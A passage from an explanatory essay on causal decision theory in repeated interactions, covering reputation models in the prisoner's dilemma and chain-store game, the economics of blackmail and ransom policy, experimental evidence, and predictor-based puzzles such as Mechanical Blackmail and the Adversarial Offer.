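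Near the end of the game the pretence breaks down, in a way that Kreps and colleagues found too complicated to describe fully. They proved instead that the number of rounds in which anybody defects has an upper limit, which depends on p and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. With the standard payoffs, their proof guarantees that Bob will imitate tit for tat while more than 8/p + 2 rounds remain. That is 82 rounds if p is 10% and 802 if p is 1%. In a game of 10,000 rounds, a doubt of 1% therefore produces more than 9,000 rounds of unbroken cooperation, if the players are in an equilibrium that they couldn't both improve on. In a game of 100 rounds, the same doubt doesn't guarantee any cooperation. Kreps and colleagues say that their bounds are loose. In one example, the bound allows defection in the last ten rounds even when Ann is certain of facing tit for tat, although defection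 should then occur only in the last round.

The model also shows that the case for constant defection is fragile. Suppose somebody tells Ann privately that Bob is a CDT agent. If Bob thinks she may not have heard, he still has reason to imitate tit for tat, and Ann does better by acting as if he had fooled her. Kreps and colleagues extend this to a case where Bob knows that she knows, but she isn't sure he knows this, and the players still cooperate until near the end. Backward induction requires many layers of belief, and in a long game a small doubt at one of them can be enough to restore cooperation.

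Not every doubt about the other player restores cooperation, however. Kreps and colleagues also considered a player who might enjoy mutual cooperation so much that he would not want to exploit it. If only one player is suspected of this, both still defect in every round. If each suspects the other, there is an equilibrium in which they cooperate until the last few rounds, but there are others in which cooperation never starts.

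The previous section's CDT agents reached 199 points each because both had mistaken suspicions about the other, but such a suspicion can also be correct. If one player in ten really does follow tit for tat, p = 10% is an accurate belief about a stranger, and the CDT agents in that population benefit from the presence of the tit-for-tat players.

### Newcomb's problem with a record

Newcomb's problem is very like a game against tit for tat if the predictor relies on the agent's past choices. Suppose she fills the opaque box the first time, and afterwards only if the agent took that box alone the previous time. Taking both boxes gains the agent $1,000 today and costs $1,000,000 next time, if there is a next time. A CDT agent will therefore take only the opaque box whenever the probability of another encounter is above one in a thousand.

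Schmidt-Petri argues for taking one box in Newcomb's problem when it is repeated indefinitely, but not when it is played once. The argument relies on Lewis's comparison with the prisoner's dilemma. If taking one box corresponds to cooperating, results about repeated dilemmas also apply to repeated Newcomb problems. Schmidt-Petri suggests that this difference between single and repeated play explains why both answers have seemed right to so many people.

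Repetition alone isn't enough to make a CDT agent take one box. If the predictor made all her forecasts from a brain scan before the series began, no choice would affect any later forecast, and a CDT agent would take both boxes every time. An open end isn't essential either. In a series of exactly ten encounters with the predictor who copies the previous choice, a CDT agent takes one box nine times and both boxes on the tenth, and leaves with $10,001,000. Taking both boxes throughout would have brought $1,010,000. This predictor follows a fixed rule and doesn't reason about what the agent will do last, so she gets the tenth forecast wrong, and the known end doesn't remove the agent's reason to take one box in the earlier rounds.

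### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments support the idea that people respond to the value of future cooperation. *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* surveys earlier work and reports that cooperation in open-ended games tends to rise with the probability of another round. It also tends to rise with the advantage of grim trigger over constant defection for a player unsure which of the two the other player has chosen.

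The most systematic evidence on games of known length comes from *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017), which reanalysed data on 340 people from five earlier experiments and added a new experiment at New York University. In the new experiment, students played 20 or 30 games, each with a new randomly chosen partner. Each game lasted either four or eight rounds, and the reward for exploiting a cooperator was either modest (the "easy" payoffs) or large (the "difficult" payoffs).

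Embrey and colleagues summarised each version by the minimum probability a player must assign to her partner using grim trigger, rather than always defecting, for grim trigger to be her better choice. With the standard payoffs this probability would be 1/(n − 1), slightly more than the 1/n above because their cooperator doesn't plan to defect in the last round. The table gives the probability for each version, calculated from their formula, and the cooperation they observed from the sixteenth game on.

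| Version | Probability of grim trigger needed | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 19.5% | 3.2% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 57.1% | 4.0% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 45.2% | 3.8% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 88.2% | 3.0% |

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the two middle versions would need the same probability, and found no statistically significant difference in first-round cooperation between the two. This counts against the common view that people cooperate more in longer games because they can't reason back through so many rounds. If that were the main reason, the eight-round version should have produced clearly more cooperation than the four-round one.

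With practice, players increasingly planned to cooperate until a certain round, as long as their partner did too, and defect from then on. The best reply to somebody who plans to defect from round 7 is to defect from round 6, so one would expect players to start defecting earlier as they gained experience. They did, but the change was slow. In the easy eight-round version, when cooperation survived the first round, the most common round for it to break down moved about one round earlier for every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated many more games. In the simulations of the easy eight-round version, some cooperation remained after 1,000 games, though it was declining. In the other three versions, it soon fell below 10%.

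Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested long-run play by recruiting people online to play 20 ten-round games a day for 20 weekdays. The payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 1, the standard payoffs on a different scale. The 94 people who completed the experiment played 375 games each on average. For about a week the first defection came earlier and earlier in the game, and then its timing stabilized. Mao and colleagues attribute the stabilization to 36 players who hardly ever defected first, even though the others exploited them. From the second day on, these 36 earned less than everyone else.

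For the remaining players, cooperating in the early rounds made sense under CDT. Over ten rounds, the calculation above requires only a 10% chance that the partner is cooperative, and nearly 40% of partners cooperated to the end. The 36 who did so are harder to interpret, because they would have earned more by defecting in the last round, whatever their partner did. But they may have valued fairness or disliked betraying a partner, and under CDT the rational choice depends on what a person cares about. Their cooperation is therefore not evidence that cooperating in the last round is rational for someone who cares only about the payoffs.

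Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They gave some players a known chance of facing a computer that played tit for tat. Cooperation increased with that chance, and they judged the model a good predictor of behaviour. Embrey and colleagues were more reserved, because although they saw signs that reputation matters, the students in their experiment also changed their beliefs a good deal from one game to the next, which the model doesn't describe.

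In all of these experiments except the games against a computer, a player's choices depend on guesses about other people and perhaps on feelings towards them. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed both in *Facing the Grim Truth*. Their participants played 24 open-ended games against a computer that used grim trigger. The researchers explained its policy, made everyone pass a quiz on it, and showed participants the computer's move in each round before they chose their own. They also announced the probability of another round, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. With their payoffs, as with the standard ones, the best policy was to cooperate throughout when this probability was above one half and defect throughout when it was below. Causal and evidential decision theorists would agree, since a participant learns nothing new about the computer's policy from her own choice.

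Of 100 students, two followed the best policy in every round of every game, as did one of 149 online workers. So did 3% of another group of students, who played in person in 2025 with generally higher probabilities of continuing. People did respond to the incentive. In the first group of students, first-round cooperation rose from about 10% at the lowest probability of continuing to 76% at the highest. Yet more than half of those students, and more than half of the online workers, cooperated at least once after defecting, even though the computer was then certain to defect for the rest of the game and cooperating could only lose them money. Many also cooperated at first and then defected in what they apparently guessed would be the last round, although the chance of another round never changed during a game.

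If people make mistakes like these when the right answer takes a few lines of algebra and nobody disputes it, their cooperation in a 100-round dilemma can't show that cooperating there is rational, and their late defections can't show that backward induction is sound. But a CDT agent can use such data to estimate how likely a stranger is to return cooperation, which it needs to know for its own calculation.

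## Repeated demands: when paying a blackmailer invites the next one

A CDT agent may cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma because cooperation today brings cooperation tomorrow. Giving in to blackmail can have the opposite effect, since a payment today may bring another demand tomorrow. The blackmailers considered here learn about a victim only from what she has already done. (Those who forecast her choice before deciding whether to threaten her are the subject of the next section.)

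### A single threat

Suppose Bob has photographs whose publication would cost Ann $1,000. He can leave her alone or demand $400 to keep them private. If he makes the demand, Ann can pay or refuse. If she refuses, Bob can publish the photographs or do nothing. Publishing would cost him $10 in time and trouble.

| How the game goes | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob makes no demand | 0 | 0 |
| Ann pays, Bob keeps quiet | −$400 | +$400 |
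| Ann refuses, Bob does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ann refuses, Bob publishes | −$1,000 | −$10 |

Once Ann has refused, Bob can't get the $400, and publishing would cost him $10. If he is a CDT agent who cares only about money, he won't publish. If Ann knows this, she refuses, and if Bob foresees her refusal, he has nothing to gain by making the demand. A threat is credible if its maker would have reason to carry it out after the victim ignored it, so Bob's threat isn't credible. A CDT agent pays a blackmailer only if she thinks paying will make enough difference to what he does. If Bob would publish with probability e after a refusal and f after a payment, Ann should pay the $400 when e − f is more than 0.4.

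Several things could make e high. Publishing might cost Bob nothing, or a refusal might make him angry enough to think revenge worth $10. He might also automate the threat by programming a computer to publish the photographs at midnight unless the money has arrived, so that he has no decision left to make by the time Ann chooses. He then risks $10 for the chance of $400, which is worthwhile if she is more than about 2.4% likely to pay. Or he may want to show other victims that he carries out his threats. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó and his co-authors model a corrupt judge who passes harsher sentences than defendants deserve if they don't bribe her, so that later defendants will pay.

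Bob's threat would also be credible if publishing made him money. Suppose a newspaper offers him $300 for the photographs. He will now sell them if Ann refuses, but he will also sell them if she pays, because $700 is better than $400. Both e and f are 1, so Ann has no reason to pay. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) analyses blackmail on the assumption that the threatener can't commit to carrying out the threat after a refusal or to dropping it after a payment. Under this assumption, blackmail fails in a single encounter, because Ann expects Bob to keep the photographs private if publishing is costly and to publish them even after she pays if it is profitable.

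### One blackmailer who keeps coming back

The promise becomes believable if Bob can demand money again. Suppose that he can make a demand every month indefinitely, that the newspaper's offer remains open, and that Ann and Bob both value a dollar next month at δ = 0.95 of a dollar today. He can expose Ann only once, which would cost her V = $1,000.

If Ann pays an amount b every month, her payments have a present value of b/(1 − δ), or 20b. Exposure now would cost her V, so she is willing to pay at most

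b = (1 − δ)V = 0.05 × $1,000 = $50

a month. Another way to see this is that each payment buys a month's delay. A loss of $1,000 next month counts as $950 today, so the delay is worth $50. If Bob asks for the full $50 each time, the payments are worth $1,000 to him over time, and Ann ends up no better off than if he had exposed her at the start.

After each payment Bob could still sell the photographs for $300. He keeps them if the payments he expects from next month onwards are worth more than that, which means 19b must exceed $300, so b must be above about $16. Any monthly payment between about $16 and $50 can therefore sustain the arrangement. In *Money Or Reputation*, Leppämäki (2025) also starts from the blackmailer's inability to promise that he won't come back, and finds that the victim has to pay him a premium to keep him from taking her money and revealing the secret anyway.

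So Ann should not try to buy Bob off with a single large sum. If she gave him $900 today and would never pay again, he would sell the photographs tomorrow. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) makes the same point about states that buy peace from stronger neighbours, and mentions medieval cities that paid for it with annual contributions.

The arrangement fails if there is a known last month. Bob would sell in that month whether or not Ann paid, so she wouldn't pay. He would then have nothing to wait for in the month before, and by backward induction the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Shavell and Spier find that in a game with a fixed number of periods, the victim pays nothing and the threatener carries out his threat. Even without a known last month, the arrangement works only if Bob takes a refusal to mean that Ann has stopped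 paying for good. If he thought she would go back to paying $50 next month, he would do better to wait than to sell.

If publishing costs Bob money, an endless series of demands doesn't help him, according to Shavell and Spier. Exposing Ann would cost him $10 and leave him with nothing to threaten her with. But Schwarz and Sonin show that he can still extract payments if he can make her exposure possible without making it certain. For example, he might leave an envelope where a journalist has a one in ten chance of finding it. Suppose Ann pays $30 a month but would stop forever if Bob didn't respond to a refusal. Her future payments are worth $570 to him, and leaving the envelope gives him a 90% chance of keeping them, so he leaves it. Paying every month costs Ann $600 in present value. Refusing once and then resuming would cost her an expected $613, so she pays.

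### Taking each demand for the last

Real victims often hope that one payment will end the matter. Suppose Bob asks for $400 every month, and Ann believes each time that he won't be back. She pays because $400 is less than the $1,000 harm she wants to avoid, and she keeps paying until her losses have a present value of $8,000, eight times that harm.

Ann can follow CDT without making this mistake, because a CDT agent considers all the effects of paying. If Bob is going to return, paying means she will face the same choice a month later. A CDT agent who expects him to return refuses any demand above $50, even if she is certain that he will expose her for refusing.

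She also ignores what she has already paid. After twenty payments of $50 she has paid $1,000, and exposure would still cost her another $1,000, so she has the same reason to make the twenty-first payment as the first.

### Many blackmailers in turn

Paying one blackmailer can also attract others. War on the Rocks recounts that after Congress sent $1 million to free ships and crews that pirates from Algiers had captured in the 1790s, pirates from Tripoli demanded a payment of their own. Refusing can't save Ann from Bob if he is set on exposing her, but it might discourage the next person who learns one of her secrets.

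Reinhard Selten devised a game with this structure in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974, published in a journal in 1978). A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town one possible competitor decides whether to enter the market. The competitors decide one after another, and each knows what happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor enters, the store can share the market or fight a price war.

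| What happens in a town | Store | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 5 | 1 |
| Competitor enters, store shares | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, store fights | 0 | 0 |

In this analogy, the store is the victim, the competitors are blackmailers, sharing is paying, and fighting is refusing at a cost to both. The store gets 40 if every competitor enters and it always shares, and 100 if they all stay out. If it fought the first 11 competitors and this deterred the other nine, it would get nothing from the 11 but still end up with 45, more than it gets by always sharing.

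Yet backward induction prescribes sharing in every town. In the twentieth, the store has no later competitors to deter, and sharing gives it 2 while fighting gives it 0, so it shares and the last competitor enters. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, as it does to the earlier rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and it requires the players' beliefs to be just as unshakeable. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, note that a competitor would still expect the store to share even if it had fought all the others. Selten thought that plausible behaviour conflicted with the game-theoretic reasoning, and that explaining how people act would require a theory of limited rationality.

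Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed that a player should treat such a game as a one-person decision problem, by assigning a probability to every later choice and using those probabilities to work out the best move. This is close to how a CDT agent reasons. Suppose the first competitor has entered, and the store expects to share with anyone who enters later. Fighting costs the store 2 now, and each of the 19 later competitors is worth 3 more to it if they stay out. The store should fight if it thinks this would lower each one's probability of entering by more than 2/57, or about 3.5 percentage points.

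### A small chance that the store is tough

Rosenthal's approach doesn't explain why the competitors would respond to a fight at all. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, supplied a reason by supposing that the competitors can't quite rule out that the store is "tough", meaning that it gains by fighting and so always fights. If the store ever shares, everyone learns that it is ordinary and every later competitor enters, so an ordinary store has a reputation to protect.

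Let p be the probability the competitors assign to the store being tough. The last competitor gets 1 by staying out and expects 2(1 − p) from entering, because only a tough store would fight in the last round. He stays out if p is above one half.

Suppose that the nineteenth competitor has entered and that p is below one half. If an ordinary store were certain to share, a fight would prove that the store was tough and keep the last competitor out, so an ordinary store would gain by fighting. If it were certain to fight, a fight would reveal nothing and the last competitor would enter anyway, so an ordinary store would gain nothing by fighting. In equilibrium, it fights with the probability that makes a fight raise p to exactly one half, so the total probability of a fight is 2p. The nineteenth competitor stays out if a fight is more likely than not, that is, if p is above one quarter.

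The threshold halves again for each earlier competitor. A competitor stays out if p is above (1/2)ⁿ, where n is the number of competitors who have yet to decide, including him. With ten left, the threshold is 1 in 1,024. If the competitors initially believe there is one chance in a thousand that the store is tough, the first 11 of the 20 stay out, and an ordinary store can expect a total of 73 instead of 40. One chance in a million would be enough to keep the first competitor out.

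Milgrom and Roberts obtain much the same result from a different doubt. In their model the store certainly loses money by fighting, but the competitors think it may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting. They find that as this doubt shrinks towards zero, the chance that it deters entry doesn't approach zero, although fights become very rare. They also show that with an endless line of competitors, the store can deter entry without any such doubt. With Selten's payoffs, a store that must fight to keep later competitors away gives up 2 now for an extra 3 in every later town, which is worthwhile if δ is at least 0.4. The endless game also has other equilibria, as does the open-ended prisoner's dilemma.

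A CDT agent can therefore refuse blackmail because of what refusing will cause. But this works only if future blackmailers learn of the refusal, and blackmail is usually private. If nobody will hear whether Ann paid Bob, refusing him does nothing to protect her from anyone else. There must also be enough future demands to justify the loss from refusing, so a CDT agent who would refuse an early demand may pay a late one.

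Kreps and Wilson show that their result is the same if one competitor has 20 chances to enter. It changes if the store is also unsure whether he is the kind who would enter even if certain of a fight. Each side then has a reputation to protect, and both may keep fighting at a loss, each hoping the other will give in first. A stubborn victim and a stubborn blackmailer could be in the same position.

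### What happens when governments refuse to pay ransom

Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers often say that refusing now will prevent kidnappings later, which is also the chain store's reason for fighting. Arin, Feess and Reich (2011) wrote in *Negotiating with terrorists* that there was still no empirical evidence for the common belief that negotiating encourages attacks.

The strongest evidence for that belief since then comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They compared the United States and Britain, which say they don't pay, with the rest of the European Union and with a group of ten countries that reportedly do, including France, Germany and Italy. They modelled kidnappings as random events whose average rate can shift between periods, and estimated when it shifted and how kidnappers' past successes in obtaining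 concessions affected it. Depending on the group of countries, they estimate that these successes led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, and 26% to 57% more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013.

Brian Michael Jenkins is more doubtful in his 2018 RAND study, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* He found 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016 in a database of terrorist incidents, an average of eight a year, and no noticeable decline that he could attribute to the policy, which dates from 1973. Americans were still the most frequent victims, followed by the British. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a 2017 study of 1,185 Western hostages, likewise found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken.

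These findings conflict less than they seem to. Americans might be the most frequent victims because so many of them are abroad, or because kidnappers are especially hostile to the United States, and still be safer than if their government paid. In *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), a press release from the University of Texas at Dallas, Todd Sandler said that Americans would be the main target whatever their government did, but that kidnappers would take even more of them if it made concessions. Counting victims can't test that claim. Brandt and colleagues' model addresses it, but their estimate is reliable only if it separated the effect of concessions from other changes over the period, such as the wars in Iraq and Syria. The groups of countries also differed less in practice than in their declared policies. According to Jenkins, kidnappers obtained concessions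 in about 11% of American cases between 2001 and 2013, and in about 24% of cases involving the countries that reportedly pay.

Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is better than the evidence that refusing them deters it. In Argentina in the 1970s, where companies paid to free their executives, ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. He gives several reasons why a policy of refusal may fail to deter. Some kidnappers don't know the policy or don't believe it, and the Reagan administration gave them reason not to when it secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. Others want publicity, which they get whether or not anyone pays, or expect the money to come from the victim's family or employer. Many seize whoever is within reach and learn the victim's nationality afterwards. In his judgment, catching the kidnappers reduced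 kidnapping most reliably.

Refusing to pay has a clearer effect on people already in captivity. New America found that among hostages held by jihadist groups, 81% of those from the European Union were freed, against 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans. Part of the gap may again reflect the kidnappers' hostility to Britain and the United States.

A family and a government can therefore reach opposite conclusions by the same causal reasoning. Refusing to pay could lead to the death of the family's relative, and because the family expects to face only one kidnapping, most of the benefit of refusing would go to strangers. The government expects many more cases and is responsible for those strangers too. American policy allows for both positions. As Jenkins explains, the government won't pay ransom itself but doesn't prosecute families who do.

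The same argument is made about ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal an organisation's data and demand money for its return. North Carolina has banned its public bodies from paying. In The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments*, a state official argues that payment doesn't guarantee the return of the data and encourages more attacks, and that the law will give criminals less reason to demand money from public bodies. The ban can have that effect only if attackers know about it and choose their targets accordingly. According to Jenkins, many kidnappers neither know about such policies nor take them into account when choosing targets.

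## How someone who can predict a causal decision theorist profits again and again

Refusing blackmail, like the chain store's price wars, deters only those who hear about it. Now suppose that a blackmailer ignores Ann's past. He studies how she reasons, works out what she would do if he threatened her, and makes the threat only if he expects her to pay. By the time Ann chooses, he has already made his prediction, and she can't change it. Her refusal also can't influence the next blackmailer if he relies on the same information about her reasoning.

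### Threats that depend on a forecast

Soares and Fallenstein describe a case they call Counterfactual Blackmail. An AI system has made a fortune on the stock market, and a researcher who is expert at predicting such systems has obtained its source code. The researcher also has a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the system and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the system can stop it only by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher is very cautious and will release the virus only when quite sure that the system will pay.

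The researcher makes the threat credible by releasing the virus before making the demand, and Bob could do the same by automating his threat. Doing this without a good forecast of the target's response would be reckless.

Suppose the system is a CDT agent and learns that the virus has already been released. Its choice can't affect the forecast or the release, so it treats both as fixed. Paying will cost it $100 million and refusing will cost at least $150 million, so it pays. But the researcher can predict this from the source code, and releases the virus because of it. If the system had been certain to refuse, the researcher would not have released the virus and the system would have lost nothing.

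The Mechanical Blackmail of Yudkowsky and Soares has the same structure with more lopsided stakes. A blackmailer has information that would do $1,000,000 of damage both to her victim and to herself. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts her victim perfectly and starts the program only if the victim will pay. A CDT agent who has received the demand compares

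E[ U | do(pay), demand ] = −$1,000

E[ U | do(refuse), demand ] = −$1,000,000

and pays. An evidential decision theorist pays too, because refusing is very bad news once the program is running. The case therefore gives no support to evidential decision theory over CDT. Under both theories, the agent takes the demand as given when she compares her options, and so leaves out the main benefit of being someone who refuses, which is that the demand would not have come. A CDT agent can see this benefit beforehand, and would pay for a way of binding herself to refuse if she got the chance early enough.

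### Fifty blackmailers

Since this blackmailer is never wrong, she never threatens a person who would refuse, so the second line of the calculation describes something that can't happen. This problem disappears if blackmailers can make mistakes. Suppose 50 unconnected blackmailers each examine Ann's reasoning once, with the same stakes as in Mechanical Blackmail. They always recognise somebody who would pay, but one time in 10,000 they wrongly threaten somebody who would refuse.

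If Ann is a CDT agent, all 50 threaten her and she loses $50,000. If she is a refuser, she expects to lose

50 × 1/10,000 × $1,000,000 = $5,000

This average combines a refuser's 99.5% chance of losing nothing with a 0.5% chance of losing at least a million.

The comparison also depends on how accurate the blackmailers are. Refusing is the better policy only if they wrongly threaten refusers less than once in 1,000 times, which is the ratio of the demand to the damage. If they did so once in 100 times, a refuser would expect to lose $500,000, ten times as much as a payer. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the demand is two thirds of the damage, so refusers do better as long as the researcher wrongly threatens them less than two thirds of the time.

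Given the stakes in Mechanical Blackmail, a reputation for refusing would not be worth acquiring even if the blackmailers did share information. Refusing the first demand would cost Ann $999,000 more than paying it, and deterring the other 49 would save her only $49,000. A refuser does better because she almost never receives a demand, and so rarely bears the cost of refusing one.

A defender of CDT can point out that Ann takes the better of her two options each time she pays, and that a refuser who receives a demand by mistake does far worse than her. On this view, Ann loses more in total because the blackmailers put her in a bad position 50 times and leave the refuser alone.

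### An extortion that CDT agents resist

CDT agents don't give in to every extortion by a predictor. In the XOR Blackmail problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares adapt from Soares and Fallenstein, Ann has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and drafts a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if either the house is sound and Ann will pay when she gets the letter, or it has termites and she won't. ("XOR" means "one or the other but not both".) Ann knows all this when the letter arrives.

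An evidential decision theorist pays. Given the letter, paying means that the house is sound and refusing means that it has termites, and she would much rather learn that she has lost $1,000 than $1,000,000. A CDT agent refuses, because paying can't change whether the house has termites. If she thinks the probability of termites is p, she expects to lose $1,000,000p + $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000p by refusing, so she does better to refuse whatever p is. This holds even if she is sure that she will refuse and concludes from the letter that she has termites.

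In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, the bad news is a company scandal that has a 0.4% chance of being real and would cost the agent $150 million. The predictor asks for $100 million. An evidential decision theorist gets the message whenever there is no scandal, and pays, so her expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150, or $100.2 million. A CDT agent doesn't pay, so she expects to lose only $0.6 million, from the risk of the scandal itself.

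The CDT agent pays in Mechanical Blackmail because paying would stop the program, but she refuses in XOR Blackmail because paying would change nothing she cares about.

### A losing bet that a CDT agent accepts

Blackmail victims cannot avoid a loss once the threat has arrived. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a case in which a CDT agent could walk away for free but still loses money on average. In this case, called the Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes, each priced at $1, and a buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction has a 75% chance of being right, and the buyer cannot make his choice unpredictable to her by randomizing.

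Whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that she predicted it and left it empty. On average, he therefore receives 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for his dollar, a loss of 25 cents. An evidential decision theorist buys nothing.

A CDT agent buys a box. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities he assigns to the seller having predicted that he would buy box 1 and box 2, and p₀ the probability he assigns to her having predicted that he would buy neither. Box 1 is full unless she predicted box 1, so he thinks it is full with probability p₀ + p₂. Likewise, he thinks box 2 is full with probability p₀ + p₁. Since the three probabilities add up to 1,

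(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

The probabilities that the two boxes are full add up to at least 1, so at least one box is full with probability 0.5 or more. A causal decision theorist's choice can't affect what is in that box, so he values buying it at 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more, compared with $0 for buying nothing. This holds whatever probabilities he starts with.

The buyer and the seller agree about her accuracy, but he considers how likely the box is to be full, while she considers how likely it is to be full if he buys it. Once he has paid, he treats his purchase as evidence and agrees with her that the box is worth only 75 cents. He could have foreseen this change. If she makes him the same kind of offer on 100 days, he will lose about $25.

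The seller can still profit if she predicts his choice correctly only 51% of the time, rather than 75%, by putting $2.02 in the other box instead of $3. He will still expect to gain at least a cent, and she will make about a cent per sale. People are often this predictable even when it costs them money. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

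Some causal decision theorists might reply that CDT isn't meant for such strange situations. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show the theory at its best.

### Paying to avoid one's own purchase

Oesterheld and Conitzer then add a chance to opt out. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer she will cancel the offer if he pays her 20 cents. He can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

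He could refuse to pay on Monday, buy nothing on Tuesday, and lose nothing. But if he is a CDT agent, he knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday. He evaluates that purchase as he would anyone else's and expects it to lose him 25 cents, so he pays 20 cents to avoid it. He now loses money for certain rather than only on average. He would pay even if he followed evidential decision theory on Monday, as long as he expected to follow CDT on Tuesday. The seller would prefer him to refuse, since she expects to make 25 cents from him the next day.

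Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, describes a similar case in which the agent doesn't lose money. She can enter Room 1 and receive $35, or enter Room 2 and take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that together contain $100. A predictor has already filled the boxes, putting $100 in the box the agent was expected not to take, or $50 in each if the agent was expected to take the envelope. Because the boxes hold $100 in total, a CDT agent always values at least one of them at $50 or more, and so won't take the envelope. But she knows before choosing a room that the box she would take will probably be empty, so she enters Room 1 and takes the $35. Spencer thinks that a perfectly rational agent would never need to protect herself from her own later choice.

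But he doesn't think a sure loss is enough to show that a theory is wrong, and he explains why with an example based on Arif Ahmed's work. In the morning an agent takes either an opaque box alone or the box and $10. The box contains $50 if a reliable predictor expected her to take it alone, and a $50 debt if not. In the evening, before opening it, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. She can risk $75 to win $25 by betting that it was right, or risk $25 to win $75 by betting that it was wrong.

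Taking one box and betting that the prediction was wrong guarantees a gain of $25. A CDT agent may instead take the extra $10 and bet that the prediction was right, which guarantees a loss of $15. Spencer calculates how much the agent values each combination in the morning and in the evening, assuming that she considers the predictor 90% reliable and that in the morning she thinks the $50 and the debt are equally likely.

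| Morning choice and evening bet | Value in the morning | Value in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that prediction was wrong | $25 | $25 |
| One box, bet that prediction was right | −$25 | $55 |
| Both boxes, bet that prediction was wrong | $35 | −$45 |
| Both boxes, bet that prediction was right | −$15 | −$15 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the agent's morning self and her evening self. Taking the extra $10 is better by her morning estimates, whichever bet she makes later, and betting that the prediction was right is better by her evening estimates, whatever she did earlier. Spencer thinks both choices are rational, just as many people think two separate players are rational to defect.

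This defence doesn't apply to the two rooms, because the earlier and later selves don't conflict there. Both use the causal calculation and conclude that every option in Room 2 is worth more than $35. The Monday offer is similar, because the buyer can see on both days that buying nothing is better than losing 20 cents. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed blames such losses on the idea that an agent has a special perspective on the acts she is considering, from which evidence available to any observer is irrelevant.

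*Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, under the assumptions about belief that these charges of inconsistency rely on, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates is similarly inconsistent. If so, inconsistency from one day to the next is not unique to CDT. This defence doesn't cover the one-day Adversarial Offer, because the buyer makes only one decision there.

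Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider changing CDT so that the buyer follows on Tuesday whatever policy he would have bound himself to on Monday. He would then turn down the Monday offer, since he could decline to buy a box without paying 20 cents to commit himself. But the seller made her prediction on Sunday, so by Monday he can no longer causally affect what is in the boxes. Buying a box still looks like the best policy to him, and he again loses 25 cents on average.

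### Choosing at random

If the buyer chose by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict, he would pick a full box at least half the time and gain at least 50 cents on average. But CDT doesn't require him to do this, because under CDT a coin toss between the boxes is worth the average of the two, which is never more than the better one is worth. When the boxes look equally good to him, he may toss a coin, but he may also take the one that comes first in the alphabet, and if he does that he will keep losing money.

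Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with an old puzzle in which a man must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted his choice perfectly and will be waiting in whichever city he chooses. The man values his life at $1,000,000, and somebody offers him, for $1, a truly random coin that would give him a 50% chance of escaping. A CDT agent declines because, whatever he believes about where Death will be, one of the cities seems to offer at least an even chance of survival without the coin. A CDT agent also wouldn't pay even one cent for the coin in the Adversarial Offer, where it would turn an average loss of 25 cents into an average gain of at least 50 cents.

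The seller can also discourage coin tossing by emptying both boxes before the buyer chooses if she sees him take out a coin. Tossing the coin would then cause him to lose his dollar, so a CDT agent leaves the coin in his pocket and the original argument applies again. Leaving the boxes empty whenever she merely predicts a coin toss works less well, because the buyer might then suspect that both are empty and keep his money.

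Some agents can't choose unpredictably. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) includes a version of the offer in which the predictor runs a simulated copy of the agent and puts the $3 in the box that the copy doesn't take. If the copy and the agent randomise independently, choosing between the boxes at random is the best policy. If both draw on the same sequence of pseudo-random numbers, they always pick the same box, so the agent finds it empty every time.

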